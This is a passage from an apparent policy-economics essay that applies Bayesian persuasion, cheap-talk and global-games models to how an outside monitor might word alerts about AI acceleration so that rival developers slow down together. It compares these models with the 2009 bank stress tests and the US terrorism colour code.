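### Wrong guesses about the developer

The two-level alert produces a posterior of 53%, only three points above the developer's threshold. If the threshold is actually 55%, the developer races after every alert, including those issued when the monitor's assessment is 80%, and society's gain falls to zero. Publishing the percentage would still bring a gain of 10. If the threshold could be anywhere between 35% and 80%, the alert is better only when the monitor is at least 87% sure (10 / 11.5) that the threshold is no higher than 53%. A monitor could hardly be that sure without measurements of real thresholds.

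Very small errors about the listener's preferences matter less. In *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) proved that such errors reduce the sender's payoff only slightly in almost all persuasion problems with finitely many states and actions. The sender can usually aim slightly above the threshold and lose little.

They also constructed an exception, in which a job candidate wants a long-term contract from a recruiter who is almost indifferent between long and short contracts, even when certain that the candidate is qualified. If the recruiter is exactly indifferent and breaks ties in the candidate's favour, the candidate can expect a payoff of 0.5, but the slightest preference for short contracts reduces it to below 0.1. A monitor could face the same problem with a developer that would barely agree to slow down even if danger were certain.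 The theorem applies only to vanishingly small errors, so it gives no guarantee for a mistake of five points.

*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) considers a sender that does not know the threshold at all. The sender's regret is the success rate it could have had with full knowledge of the listener, minus the rate it gets. If the sender knows only how the listener ranks the states, it can keep regret to at most 1/e, or about 37 percentage points, however many states there are. If it doesn't know the ranking, it has no useful guarantee when there are many states.

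A monitor probably knows the ranking, since developers should find slowing more attractive when danger is more likely. But a shortfall of up to 37 points is large when even the best rule in the running example leads the developer to slow only 53.3% of the time. The rules that minimise regret often need infinitely many messages, while a two-level alert has only two. In an earlier draft on censorship by Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2019), the sender also hides less when it is less certain of the listener's preferences.

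The monitor can also be wrong about the developer's prior. In the example, 40% of alerts reflect an assessment of 80%. A developer that thinks the share is below one third will estimate the danger at under 50% and race. Publishing the 80% figure itself avoids this problem, because its meaning doesn't depend on how often the developer expected to see it.

The prosecutor in *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) faces the same difficulty, having to infer what share of defendants are guilty from a court's past conviction rate of 40% without knowing how zealous earlier prosecutors were. The true share could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The safest plan is to assume 20% and recommend conviction for every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones, which guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40%. A monitor could likewise plan for the most sceptical plausible developer, but it would have hardly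 any past decisions to help it infer what that developer believes.

A monitor may prefer to reveal more when its prior differs from developers' priors. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* considers two people who disagree about how likely something is but agree on what an experiment's results would mean. The person with the higher prior expects a more informative experiment to raise the other's estimate by more on average. A monitor that thinks developers are complacent should therefore expect detailed evidence to alarm them. The developers could welcome the same evidence because they expect it to calm the monitor.

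Developers also have their own evidence, which may be the most serious difficulty for AI. Anthropic, for example, would have seen through any pooling of its own results. Evidence that lowers a posterior of 53% to 49% would lower one of 80% only to about 77%, so private information can easily make the pooled alert ineffective while a published 80% still works.

Dworczak and Pavan, in *Preparing for the Worst but Hoping for the Best*, propose a cautious procedure for such cases. The sender first finds the rules that do best when outside information and listeners' responses are as unfavourable as possible, then chooses among them by how well they do under more favourable conditions. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) builds on their approach. Its sender assumes that a listener with several equally good choices will pick the one the sender likes least, so a rule that leaves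 the developer at exactly 50% would fail.

### Whether planned vagueness is manipulation

The two-level alert works only because the developer cannot tell whether the figure behind it is 35% or 80%. A critic could fairly object that the monitor withholds the figure to get the developer to make a decision it would not make if it knew the figure.

The usual reply is that the rule is public. The developer knows that "alert" covers both figures and correctly works out a 53% chance of danger, since danger would be present after 53% of alerts in the long run. A single rational listener also cannot lose on average by paying attention, because it could always ignore the message and act on its prior. In the example, the developer gains 1.5 points from the two-level alert and nothing from silence.

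This reply is correct, but it compares the alert only with silence, which makes the alert look better for the developer. If the monitor published the percentage, the developer would gain 6 points. The alert isn't deceptive, but it gives the developer only a quarter of that gain. Whether this is fair depends on why the thresholds differ. Here they differ because the developer ignores most of the damage to outsiders, and a public body can reasonably decline to help it do that.

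A monitor that valued slowdowns for their own sake would be harder to defend. The public rule at least helps outsiders recognise such a monitor, because its alerts would also cover some of the 5% results.

The reply also assumes that readers understand the rule. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, studied an algorithm that picks out a few facts about a case for a person to consider. A policy that is optimal for readers who take into account why the algorithm chose those facts can do arbitrarily badly with readers who don't, even though the algorithm's designer and the reader want the same thing. A developer's policy staff would presumably study a monitor's rule carefully. Most legislators and voters would get the alert from a news story, and might take it to mean 80%, or very little. Kamenica and Gentzkow themselves suggested that if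 persuasion systematically harms listeners in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

Even rational listeners can end up worse off for listening when they decide as a group. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes a politician who designs a public test of a proposal so that, whatever the result, some large enough coalition approves it. The proposal always passes, and all the voters are worse off than they would be without the politician's influence. This can happen even when the voters' preferences are closely aligned. The guarantee that a listener cannot lose by listening therefore does not extend to a legislature or a group of governments voting on a slowdown.

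To rely on the public-rule defence, a monitor has to publish which assessments each level covers, and roughly how often it expects to reach them, before it investigates. Otherwise readers have to guess, as they did with Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" in August.

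## Announcements that leave joint slowing as the only equilibrium

The two-level alert persuades a developer to slow if it is sure its rival will too, but when two developers hear the same alert, neither can be sure of that. In the running example, the alert's 53% is above the 50% each developer needs in order to slow if the other slows, but below the 75% it needs if the other races. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to slow, and also for both to race. If each developer expects the other to race, neither will ever slow, even though the monitor issues an alert half the time.

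The monitor then fails to get joint slowing even when its result is 80%. Publishing that figure would lead each developer to slow whatever it expected of its rival, but the alert does not distinguish 80% results from 35% ones. Publishing exact percentages would produce joint slowing 20% of the time, even if the developers did not trust each other. As with doubts about a developer's threshold, the vaguer rule is worth the risk only if the monitor is at least 87% sure that the developers will settle on joint slowing.

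### Designing for the worst equilibrium

Most work on information design assumes that players will follow the designer's recommendations as long as nobody gains by deviating alone, which in effect lets the designer pick the equilibrium. Under adversarial equilibrium selection, the designer instead assumes that players will settle on the worst equilibrium the rule allows. To guarantee joint slowing, a monitor therefore needs a rule under which it is no longer an equilibrium for both players to race after an alert.

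When actions are strategic complements, a simple procedure finds the worst equilibrium. Every developer starts out racing. Any developer that would strictly gain by slowing, given what the others are doing at that point, switches, and this repeats until no other developer would gain by switching. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (Farhadi and Chli, 2026) uses this procedure to model agents that cooperate only if they would gain from it even under pessimistic beliefs. In its calculations for vaccination and the adoption of a new technology, designs that assumed the best equilibrium systematically overestimated the welfare that would result with such cautious agents.

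Pessimism seems a reasonable starting point for AI, because the developers are already racing and each would have to change course. It may still be too gloomy, since companies whose chief executives have all publicly favoured a slower pace could perhaps do better than the worst equilibrium.

Ebert, Kadane and colleagues, in *Information Design in Coordination Games with Risk Dominant Equilibrium Selection*, propose an intermediate assumption. Their players choose the good equilibrium only if it is also risk dominant, which in a symmetric game means that a player would choose it if the other player were equally likely to choose either action. If a developer's gain from slowing rises with the probability of danger at the same rate whether or not its rival slows, its threshold is 62.5% when the rival is equally likely to slow or race, halfway between 50% and 75%. Ebert and colleagues judge that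 experiments on balance support risk dominance as a description of how people choose.

### Pass/fail tests for a crowd of investors

The fullest treatment of public announcements under the worst equilibrium is a banking model in *Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025). A very large number of small investors each decide whether to put money into a bank, and investing pays only if the bank survives. The bank has strength θ and survives if the share of investors who put money in is greater than 1 − θ, so at θ = 0.3 more than 70% of them must invest. Whatever the investors do, the bank fails if θ is at or below 0 and survives if θ is above 1.

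Each investor has some private information about θ. A policymaker commits to a public test, learns θ and announces the result. If the policymaker trusted the investors, it would only have to announce whether θ was above 0, and they would rescue every bank that could be rescued. Inostroza and Pavan assume instead that investors stay away whenever some reasonable belief about what the others will do would justify it.

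In the AI version of the model, "slow" replaces "invest" and "the slowdown holds" replaces "the bank survives". θ then describes how many developers can keep going without the slowdown failing. The pass grade corresponds to the alert, because both are meant to get their audience to act. This version assumes that a developer gains by slowing if enough others also slow, and loses by slowing if they don't.

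Their main result is that the best policy leads every investor to do the same thing after any announcement, without letting them learn exactly how strong the bank is. The proof takes any test and works out whether the bank would survive if investors responded in the way worst for the bank. The policymaker then publishes that outcome along with the original result. When the added message is "survives", investors can rule out every case where investing would have lost them money. Anyone who would have invested before still does, and everyone else now has reason to invest. The bank's chance of default is the same as before, and no investor is worse off.

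A good test has to leave investors uncertain about θ, because nobody has a reason to invest alone in a bank they know is middling. If everybody learned that θ was 0.6, they would know that the bank needed more than 40% of them to invest, and staying away together would again be an equilibrium. A good test leaves some investors confident enough to invest whatever the others do. The rest invest because they expect those investors to, and nobody can tell which kind the others are.

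This result suggests that a monitor does not need to get developers to agree on how dangerous acceleration is. The kind of disagreement that remained after METR's assessment may even help joint slowing, as long as the announcement leaves no doubt about what everyone will do next. Agreement that the danger is moderate could be worse for joint slowing, because every developer would then know that no other had reason to slow alone.

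The policymaker can often announce just a pass or a fail. Inostroza and Pavan prove that further detail does not help the policymaker if private information has the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that higher signals are relatively more likely when the bank is stronger. Under this condition, an investor who was more optimistic than another before the test will still be more optimistic after it, whatever the policymaker announces.

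They also construct a case in which announcing only pass or fail is not enough. Investors need the chance of survival to be slightly above one half before they invest. After a plain pass for every bank with θ above 0, they put the chance that the bank could survive with no support at all at only 50%, so they stay away if they expect one another to. Suppose the policymaker also announces whether the bank's strength is "extreme" (far from θ = 1 in either direction) or "intermediate". After "extreme", investors with one kind of private signal put the chance that the bank would survive unaided at 8/15, or 53%, so they invest regardless of what others do. The other investors, knowing this, put the chance of survival at 73% or more and invest too. After "intermediate", the two groups swap roles, so the extra detail rescues every bank that can be rescued.

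For AI, the condition means that whichever developer was more worried before the alert must still be more worried after it. This is plausible if the monitor announces a single overall figure. It could fail if an announcement combined evidence on, say, coding and mathematics, and different parts of it alarmed different developers.

The best test can also be non-monotone, passing some weaker banks while failing some stronger ones. If the errors in investors' private signals are small and bounded, an investor whose signal points to a borderline bank knows the bank is not very weak, so whether very weak banks pass doesn't affect this investor's decision. The policymaker can therefore pass a narrow band of much weaker banks and, to keep everyone investing, fail an even narrower band just above the old cutoff, so that fewer banks default overall. When private information is very precise, the best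 rule without randomisation alternates between pass and fail over many thin bands.

Such bands work because they stop it from becoming common knowledge among investors that a bank is in the vulnerable range. An AI monitor using the same approach might issue an alert at 40% and at 60% but not at 50%, which would be hard to explain to a legislature.

Inostroza and Pavan give two conditions under which a single cutoff is best. The investor on the borderline must think it possible that the bank is beyond saving, and the policymaker's benefit from saving a bank must rise fast enough with the bank's strength. A policymaker that cares only about the number of defaults fails the second condition. An AI monitor that shares society's aims seems closer to meeting it, since in the running example society gains 50 points from slowing at an assessment of 80% and only 5 points at 35%.

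### Private letters to two developers

Inostroza and Pavan require the policymaker to tell everyone the same thing. A designer that can tell different players different things can achieve more. In *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024) worked out how much more when the players have no private information of their own.

The paper's leading example has two investors, one with slightly higher costs than the other. If the designer can choose the equilibrium, it can get an average of 1.9 investors to invest. However, the recommendations that achieve this also allow an equilibrium in which neither ever invests. If the designer instead uses private messages to maximize investment in the worst equilibrium, the average is 1.5. Under the best such design, either both invest or neither does, even though their costs differ.

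The method can be applied to the running example with sealed letters.

1. After every assessment of 80%, and after 40% of the assessments of 35%, the monitor sends each developer an alert with a number on it. Otherwise both letters read "normal".
2. After one in twenty of the 80% results, both alerts carry the number 1.
3. For every other alert, the monitor draws a starting number at random. The number 1 has a probability of 1%, and each later number is 1% less likely than the one before it. The monitor tosses a coin, sends the starting number to one developer and sends the next number up to the other.

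Each developer knows this procedure but sees only its own letter. A developer that receives the number 1 puts the chance of danger at about 78%, because most letters with that number follow an assessment of 80%. Its estimate is above 75%, so slowing is its dominant action, the better choice whatever its rival does.

A developer that receives the number 2 knows that its rival has either 1 or 3, with almost equal chances. A rival with 1 will slow. Even if a rival with 3 would race, the chance that the rival slows is at least one half, and at one half the developer needs a posterior of 62.5% to slow. Its posterior is 62.6%, so it slows. The same reasoning then applies to a developer with 3, whose rival has 2 or 4, and to each higher number in turn. In the only equilibrium, therefore, both developers slow after every alert.

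Most of these developers would race if they expected their rival to race. They slow because a rare letter makes slowing dominant for whoever receives it. Since each developer is unsure of the other's number, those with the next number up also slow, and so on through the higher numbers.

Morris and colleagues call the general condition sequential obedience. It concerns an imagined procedure in which the designer approaches the players one at a time in a random order and recommends that they act. Each player must strictly prefer to follow the recommendation even if it expects only those approached earlier to act. The order is imaginary because the real letters arrive together and the developers decide at the same time. Morris and colleagues proved that the condition is necessary and, with minor additions, sufficient for a result that holds even in the worst equilibrium. They assume that in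 at least one state acting is dominant for everyone. In the running example, the assessment of 80% satisfies this assumption.

Suppose an alert follows every 80% result and a share *q* of the 35% results. Each developer comes first in the imaginary order half the time, when it needs 75%, and second half the time, when it needs 50%. Sequential obedience therefore requires

0.2 × [½ × (80 − 75) + ½ × (80 − 50)] + 0.3*q* × [½ × (35 − 75) + ½ × (35 − 50)] > 0

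which simplifies to 3.5 − 8.25*q* > 0, so *q* must be below 42.4%. No cleverer set of letters can raise this limit. Above it, both racing would be risk dominant after an alert, and a small chance of receiving a letter that makes slowing dominant could no longer dislodge it.

The limit is the same for more than two identical developers if each additional developer that slows makes slowing more attractive to the rest by the same amount. In Farhadi and Chli's version of the model, the designer scores each state, sorts the states by score and picks a cutoff, using a lottery for at most one borderline state. Here the borderline state is the assessment of 35%.

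In *On Information Design in Games*, Mathevet, Perego and Taneva (2020) earlier studied how far a designer can shape players' beliefs about one another's beliefs. They extended the concave envelope method from one listener to several and allowed for different ways of selecting an equilibrium. In a symmetric case with two players and two states, their best design needs far fewer messages than one that uses a long chain of numbers. A companion note by Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) showed that simple noisy private signals of the state are enough for a continuum of identical players.

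### How much each rule achieves

For a public alert, both developers have the same posterior and know that they do. If the required posterior is *t*, the alert can follow at most this share of the 35% results:

*q* = 0.2 × (80 − *t*) / [0.3 × (*t* − 35)]

At *t* = 50 the formula gives 1.33, so the alert can follow all of them. At *t* = 75 it gives 1 / 12, or 8.3%. The limit for the private letters is 3.5 / 8.25, or 42.4%, the same as for a public alert with *t* = 62.5.

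| Announcement rule | Posterior needed after an alert | Share of 35% results followed by an alert | How often both slow | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public alert, developers trust each other | 50% | 100% | 50% | 11.5 |
| Private letters, worst equilibrium | Above 62.5% | Just under 42.4% | Just under 32.7% | 10.6 |
| Public alert, worst equilibrium | Above 75% | Just under 8.3% | Just under 22.5% | 10.1 |
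| Exact percentage, worst equilibrium | No alert | No alert | 20% | 10.0 |

A monitor that expects the worst gains almost nothing by issuing a vague public alert instead of publishing the figure. The alert raises how often both developers slow by 2.5 points and society's gain by a tenth of a point, but it requires a lottery over the 35% results.

Private letters would raise society's gain by about another half point, but only if two companies with strong reasons to talk keep their letters secret from each other. Suppose the developers compare letters and find the numbers 57 and 58. Both then know that neither received the number 1, both put the danger at 62.6%, and it is again an equilibrium for both to race. Morris and colleagues showed that if the designer must allow for the most damaging pattern of leaks, it can do no better than a public signal. Private letters therefore look weaker in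 practice than in the table.

The letters also require a lot of reasoning. Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, tested public and private recommendations in a laboratory investment game with two receivers. Public recommendations were more persuasive when the receivers' actions were complements, by a wider margin than theory predicted, and private ones led to noisier behaviour. Receivers followed 78% to 90% of recommendations where theory predicted that they would follow them, and still followed 66% where it did not predict that they would follow them all. Ziegler's designs assumed the favourable equilibrium, so the experiment did not test the numbered letters. But people who find a single private recommendation confusing are unlikely to complete a chain of a hundred inferences, and each developer would have to trust its rival to complete it too.

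If Ebert and colleagues are right about risk dominance, the monitor does not need to send letters. A public alert that produces a posterior of 62.5% would be enough, and the monitor could issue it after 42.4% of the 35% results. This alert would do as well as the best private design, even if the developers talked freely.

All these rules are for a monitor that makes only one announcement. *Informational Puts* found that a designer who can respond over time can eliminate the gap between the best and worst equilibria.

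### The bank stress tests of 2009

Nobody has tried such a rule on AI developers. The closest case is the stress test that US regulators ran on the 19 largest bank holding companies in early 2009, when investors doubted that the banks could survive the recession. The regulators estimated how much each bank would lose over two years if the economy did worse than expected, and how much capital it would then lack.

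On 7 May 2009 the Federal Reserve published the results bank by bank. Losses in the adverse scenario came to about $600 billion, and ten of the banks needed a total of about $75 billion in new capital. Investors could see the size of each shortfall and the types of loan behind the losses, not just which banks had passed or failed.

Bank shares had been recovering since March and rose further around the release. By November, nine of the ten banks that fell short had raised enough capital, and only GMAC, the car lender, still had to turn to the government. Investors did not abandon these banks after the regulators named them.

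It is hard to say how much of this the announcement caused, because the US Treasury had already promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. That promise made investing safer whatever other investors did, so it weakened the bad equilibrium directly. A monitor of AI acceleration cannot make a comparable offer to a developer that slows alone.

Studies of share prices suggest that the stress tests did convey information. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares in banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls did worse when the results came out. Investors would have learned little from a bare pass or fail. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2017) included later rounds and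 found unusually large price movements and trading volumes around the disclosures, especially for riskier banks.

Neither finding shows whether the tests removed a bad equilibrium. The theory is about what investors believed about one another, and prices show only that they learned something about the banks. The tests also lack a comparison group, since no similar banks in the same crisis received only a grade.

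Bank supervisors disagreed about how much to publish. In 2016 a director of the European Banking Authority told the *Financial Times*, "We need to move away from simple pass/fail policies." Critics of the European tests also complained that the authorities withheld details of the simulations. Pavan and Inostroza (2021) replied in *Persuasion in Global Games with Application to Stress Testing* that simple grades might be optimal, because agreement about a bank's soundness can make coordination harder. The American experience of 2009 does not refute them, but it shows that detailed disclosure can at least coincide with a recovery when it is backed by money.

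### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A bank has thousands of investors, and no single one decides whether it survives. Only a handful of developers work at the frontier of AI, and any one of them can wreck a slowdown. They can also talk to each other directly. The two-developer model accounts for the small number of developers, but it assumes that their only information comes from the monitor's letters, when real developers also have their own evidence.

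The developers are also unequal, which can help the monitor. Suppose one developer would slow alone at 71% and the other at 79%, and that each needs 25 points less if its rival slows. A public alert that produces a posterior just above 71% leads the first developer to slow whatever its rival does. The second then needs only 54%, so it slows too. The monitor can issue this alert after almost 17% of the 35% results, twice as many as when both developers needed 75%. Here the monitor has to convince the more willing developer first, and the other has to know that the first is convinced.

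Morris and colleagues found that the best design still has everyone acting together as long as the differences between players are not too large. With 25 points of complementarity, the thresholds for slowing alone can differ by up to 25 points, assuming each developer's slowing matters equally to the other. But a small company may care a great deal whether the leader slows, while the leader cares little whether the small company does. In that case, sequential obedience still applies, but the midpoint of 62.5% does not.

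All of these figures depend on thresholds that have not been measured, and an error of a few points could change the result. If both developers needed 81% rather than 75% to slow alone, even an assessment of 80% would not make slowing dominant. No letter could then start the chain, and both racing would remain an equilibrium under every possible announcement rule. The monitor could therefore no longer guarantee joint slowing, although it could still hope for it.

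Some developers may also find racing more attractive when others slow, because they could take the lead or win over the slower companies' customers. Their actions are then strategic substitutes, and the argument from the worst equilibrium no longer works in the same way. Morris and colleagues can extend it to one case, in which the designer wants every player to act in every state. Each player must then prefer to act once those before it have acted, whatever those after it do. In the running example, no announcement can raise a developer's belief above 80%, so a developer that needs a belief of 82% to slow when its rival slows would fail this test. Joint slowing would then not be an equilibrium. Such a developer would slow only if something changed its payoffs, as the Treasury's promise of capital did for investors in 2009. Inspections that could detect racing, backed by penalties, might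 do this.

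## Alert levels: why announcements become coarse and how warning scales have worked

Every announcement rule compared so far assumes that the monitor is bound to follow it. Such a monitor may choose coarse levels because they persuade developers better than exact figures do. A monitor that is not bound may have to use coarse levels to be believed. If developers know that it wants them to slow down more than they themselves want to, they will not take its exact figures at face value and will believe only vague announcements.

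Both monitors publish "alert" instead of a percentage, so they look the same to outsiders. The monitor that chose to be vague could switch to exact figures whenever it liked, but the one that developers distrust would first have to give them a reason to believe the figures.

### Why developers would discount an exact figure

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which introduced the standard model of cheap talk, proves that a biased sender in effect reports only which of several intervals its information falls in.

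To apply the model to AI, suppose that a developer can slow by any amount from 0 (no change) to 1 (a full stop). Only the monitor learns *m*, the amount that would be best for the developer, and every value of *m* is equally likely. The monitor wants the developer to slow by *m* + *b*, because it also counts the harm to outsiders. Both sides know *b*, the monitor's bias towards alarm. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual slowing and the amount it wants.

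If *b* is 0.1 and the developer believes any figure it hears, a monitor that finds 0.5 will report 0.6. Once the developer expects this and subtracts 0.1, the monitor has a reason to add 0.2, and the developer can no longer rely on exact figures.

Two levels can survive. Let the monitor say "low" when *m* is below a cut-off *c*, and "high" otherwise.

1. A developer that hears "low" slows by the average of that range, *c*/2. After "high" it slows by (1 + *c*)/2.
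2. When *m* is exactly *c*, the monitor must find both messages equally good. If it preferred one, it would also send that one a little way past the cut-off.
3. The slowing it wants at the cut-off, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the developer's two responses. This gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The developer slows by 0.15 after "low" and by 0.65 after "high". A monitor at the cut-off wants it to slow by 0.4, which is equally far from both.

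With more levels, the same condition makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it, so *n* levels fit only if 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1. At a bias of 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two levels and 1.2 for three, so at most two levels fit.

| Monitor's bias | Most levels possible | Ranges | Reduction in the developer's uncertainty (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Exact figure | 100% |
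| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% |

When a monitor is biased towards alarm, its most alarming message is always its least precise. The monitor is tempted to say "high" too often, and it holds back only when "high" would make the developer slow by more than even the monitor wants. "High" has that effect only if it also covers much worse evidence. For example, if the cut-off were 0.5, a monitor that found 0.45 would want the developer to slow by 0.55. It would say "high", because the resulting slowdown of 0.75 is closer to what it wants than the 0.25 it would get by saying "low".

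Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, analyzes the opposite bias, in which the sender wants a weaker response than the listener does. The reassuring message then covers the widest range. A company that reports on its own acceleration may well have this bias. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" covered a wide range, which fits the pattern, but one sentence in one report is weak evidence.

This vagueness hurts both the developer and the monitor. At a bias of 0.1, using two levels instead of exact figures that the developer believes raises each one's average loss by about 0.031. The monitor would therefore gain if it could commit to publishing the exact figure.

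The running example works differently because its developers either slow or race. A monitor that shares society's aims wants them to race at 5% and slow at both 35% and 80%, so it has no reason to misuse a two-level alert and does not need commitment to be believed. Developers would not believe exact percentages, because the monitor would report 80% when the true figure was 35%. The two-level alert works only if each developer is sure that its rival will slow. If developers need an estimate of 75% before they slow, no message can persuade them, because the monitor would send the same message at 35% and their updated estimate would be too low. Only a monitor with commitment could then get both developers to slow, by publishing the percentage.

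Kawamura also found that yes-or-no messages are a robust way to communicate when exaggeration is the main distortion. But Dean notes that there is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message, so no choice of words guarantees that anyone will listen. Dean also notes that the words are arbitrary, so the names of football teams would work just as well.

Cheap talk between the developers could also help, but only if none of them would gain by breaking its word. In Dean's example, a hunt succeeds only if every villager joins. Hunting is a bigger burden for some villagers than for others, and each knows only their own burden. Without talking, nobody hunts. If they first announce "yes" or "no", those with a small enough burden say "yes", and they all hunt if everyone says "yes". The answers are honest because a villager who said "yes" and stayed at home would gain nothing.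 A developer that promised to slow down and kept racing might gain the lead, so the statements of September 2026 are less informative than a villager's "yes".

### When governments are listening too

Jeremy Stein used the same model in 1989 to explain why the Federal Reserve's statements about future policy could be credible but not completely precise. In his version, the Fed's only audience was currency speculators. Farrell and Gibbons, in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), studied what happens when a second audience is listening.

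The model has two possible states, here "danger" and "no danger", and each audience chooses between two actions. The illustrative numbers below show how much better off the monitor is when an audience acts on the truth than when it acts on a lie, so a negative number means the monitor would gain by lying. In private, an audience can believe the monitor only if neither of that audience's numbers is negative. In public, the audiences can believe it only if the total of their numbers is not negative in either state.

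| Case | Developers (no danger, danger) | Governments (no danger, danger) | Total | Who can believe the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided discipline | −1, +3 | +2, +1 | +1, +4 | Governments in private, both in public |
| Mutual discipline | −1, +3 | +2, −2 | +1, +1 | Nobody in private, both in public |
| Subversion | +1, +3 | +2, −4 | +3, −1 | Developers in private, nobody in public |

Under one-sided discipline, the monitor would like developers to slow down even when there is no danger, but it is more concerned that a false alarm would push governments into clumsy emergency laws, so developers can believe what it says in public. Under mutual discipline, the monitor also worries that a true warning would make governments race for control of the technology. It is tempted to exaggerate the danger to developers and play it down to governments, and these temptations cancel out when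 it speaks publicly. Under subversion, developers could believe the monitor if it spoke only to them, but its worry about governments is so large that they can't believe what it says in public.

If the monitor trusts governments to respond sensibly to a warning, their presence should therefore make its public alerts more believable. But if it expects a true warning to set off a race between states, developers have reason to doubt its reassurances as well.

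In this model, a monitor that each audience can believe in private is also believable in public. This result does not extend to a scale with three levels. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, gave the sender three possible types and found cases in which the sender can credibly convey information in private but none in public.

A monitor may also prefer to stay silent even when people would believe it. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will be promoted but says nothing, because the other would leave if they knew. A monitor could be in a similar position if developers would withdraw its access after news of danger and governments would cut its budget after news of safety.

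In the model, neither audience cares what the other does, but in practice developers care what governments do. A developer that hears a public warning may expect legislators to restrain its rivals, which would make slowing down more attractive to it.

### Checkable evidence and redaction

Cheap talk is the extreme case in which nobody can check the sender's message. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which the sender can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it.

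Suppose a company's acceleration factor is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3, and the company wants readers to think it is low. It can either publish an audited figure or stay silent. If all companies stayed silent, readers would assume a factor of 2 on average, so a company at 1.5 would do better to publish. Once every company below 2 publishes, readers assume that a silent one is at 2.5 on average, so companies between 2 and 2.5 publish too. This continues until only a company at 3 has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers assume that any silent company is at 3.

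The inference is weaker when silence may have an innocent explanation. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing future earnings. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* covers Dye's work alongside later work by Jung and Kwon. In the version taught there, a manager has information only with some probability, so investors who see no disclosure cannot be sure there was anything to disclose.

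A right to redact has much the same effect. Suppose a quarter of companies have to redact their figure, whatever it is, to protect real trade secrets, and readers cannot tell which companies these are. The others then publish figures up to 2.33 and withhold anything higher. Readers then estimate a silent company's figure at 2.33 instead of 3, so a company at 2.9 benefits from staying silent. If *q* is the share of companies that have to redact, the cut-off is 1 + 2/(1 + √*q*). Even if *q* is only 1%, the estimate for a silent company falls to 2.82.

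Readers need not assume the worst about Anthropic's redactions, because METR saw the evidence and could publish its conclusions. But they still do not know whether each redacted item suggested faster or slower progress than the public evidence. If METR could have labeled each item this way, readers could have reconstructed much of the inference, and the labels would probably have revealed little of what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

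A right to veto is worse than a right to redact, because a veto can hide that a review ever existed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about the published review, but readers can't infer anything from a vetoed review if they don't know that someone wrote it. A monitor can fix this by announcing each review when it starts. The three reviewers expected different terms in future.

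The argument that silence means bad news also holds only if the company wants to move all readers' beliefs in the same direction. A company selling shares may want investors to think it is accelerating and regulators to think it is not, and its silence would then be ambiguous. These opposing incentives may also make its public claims more believable, much as Farrell and Gibbons suggest for a firm that wants to look rich to bond raters and poor to its union.

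### The terrorism colour code

The United States introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System on 11 March 2002, after the September 11 attacks. It had five colours, from green for the lowest threat to red for the highest. Officials raised the national level from yellow to orange five times in the first two years and lowered it again within about a month each time. They never lowered it below yellow, so in practice the national scale had two levels. Air travel stayed at orange from August 2006 until the system ended. Cheap talk would produce a similar two-level scale if officials had a strong bias towards alarm. Officials' fear of lowering the level just before an attack could also explain it.

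The colours did not tell most people what to do. Janet Napolitano, the homeland security secretary who abolished them, complained that they often presented "little practical information", according to Surf Wiki's *National Terrorism Advisory System*. The Sundial, a student newspaper, reported that the department's advisory council found the system ineffective, lacking in credibility and unclear about what each level meant. The public did respond at least once, during the orange alert of February 2003, when officials advised households to store plastic sheeting and duct tape and shops around Washington sold out. People were probably reacting to the advice more than to the colour.

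In July 2009 Napolitano set up a bipartisan task force to assess the system, and the task force's findings shaped the replacement, according to a departmental text in City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*. Since April 2011 there have been two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that is credible, specific and impending. Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* lists a sunset provision, under which an alert expires on a set date. Officials therefore no longer have to decide to lower the level, the decision they had found hardest.

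The new system had the opposite fault. Its threshold for an alert was so high that officials issued none for more than four years. Zuckerman's *National Terrorism Threat Level* describes a week in 2012 when the FBI foiled a plot and the authorities warned religious organisations about possible violence, all without a national alert. The warnings went to people who could use them, so the lack of an alert may have done little harm. But in December 2015 the department began to issue bulletins about general trends in the threat, evidently because it wanted something between silence and an alert.

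### Volcano alert levels

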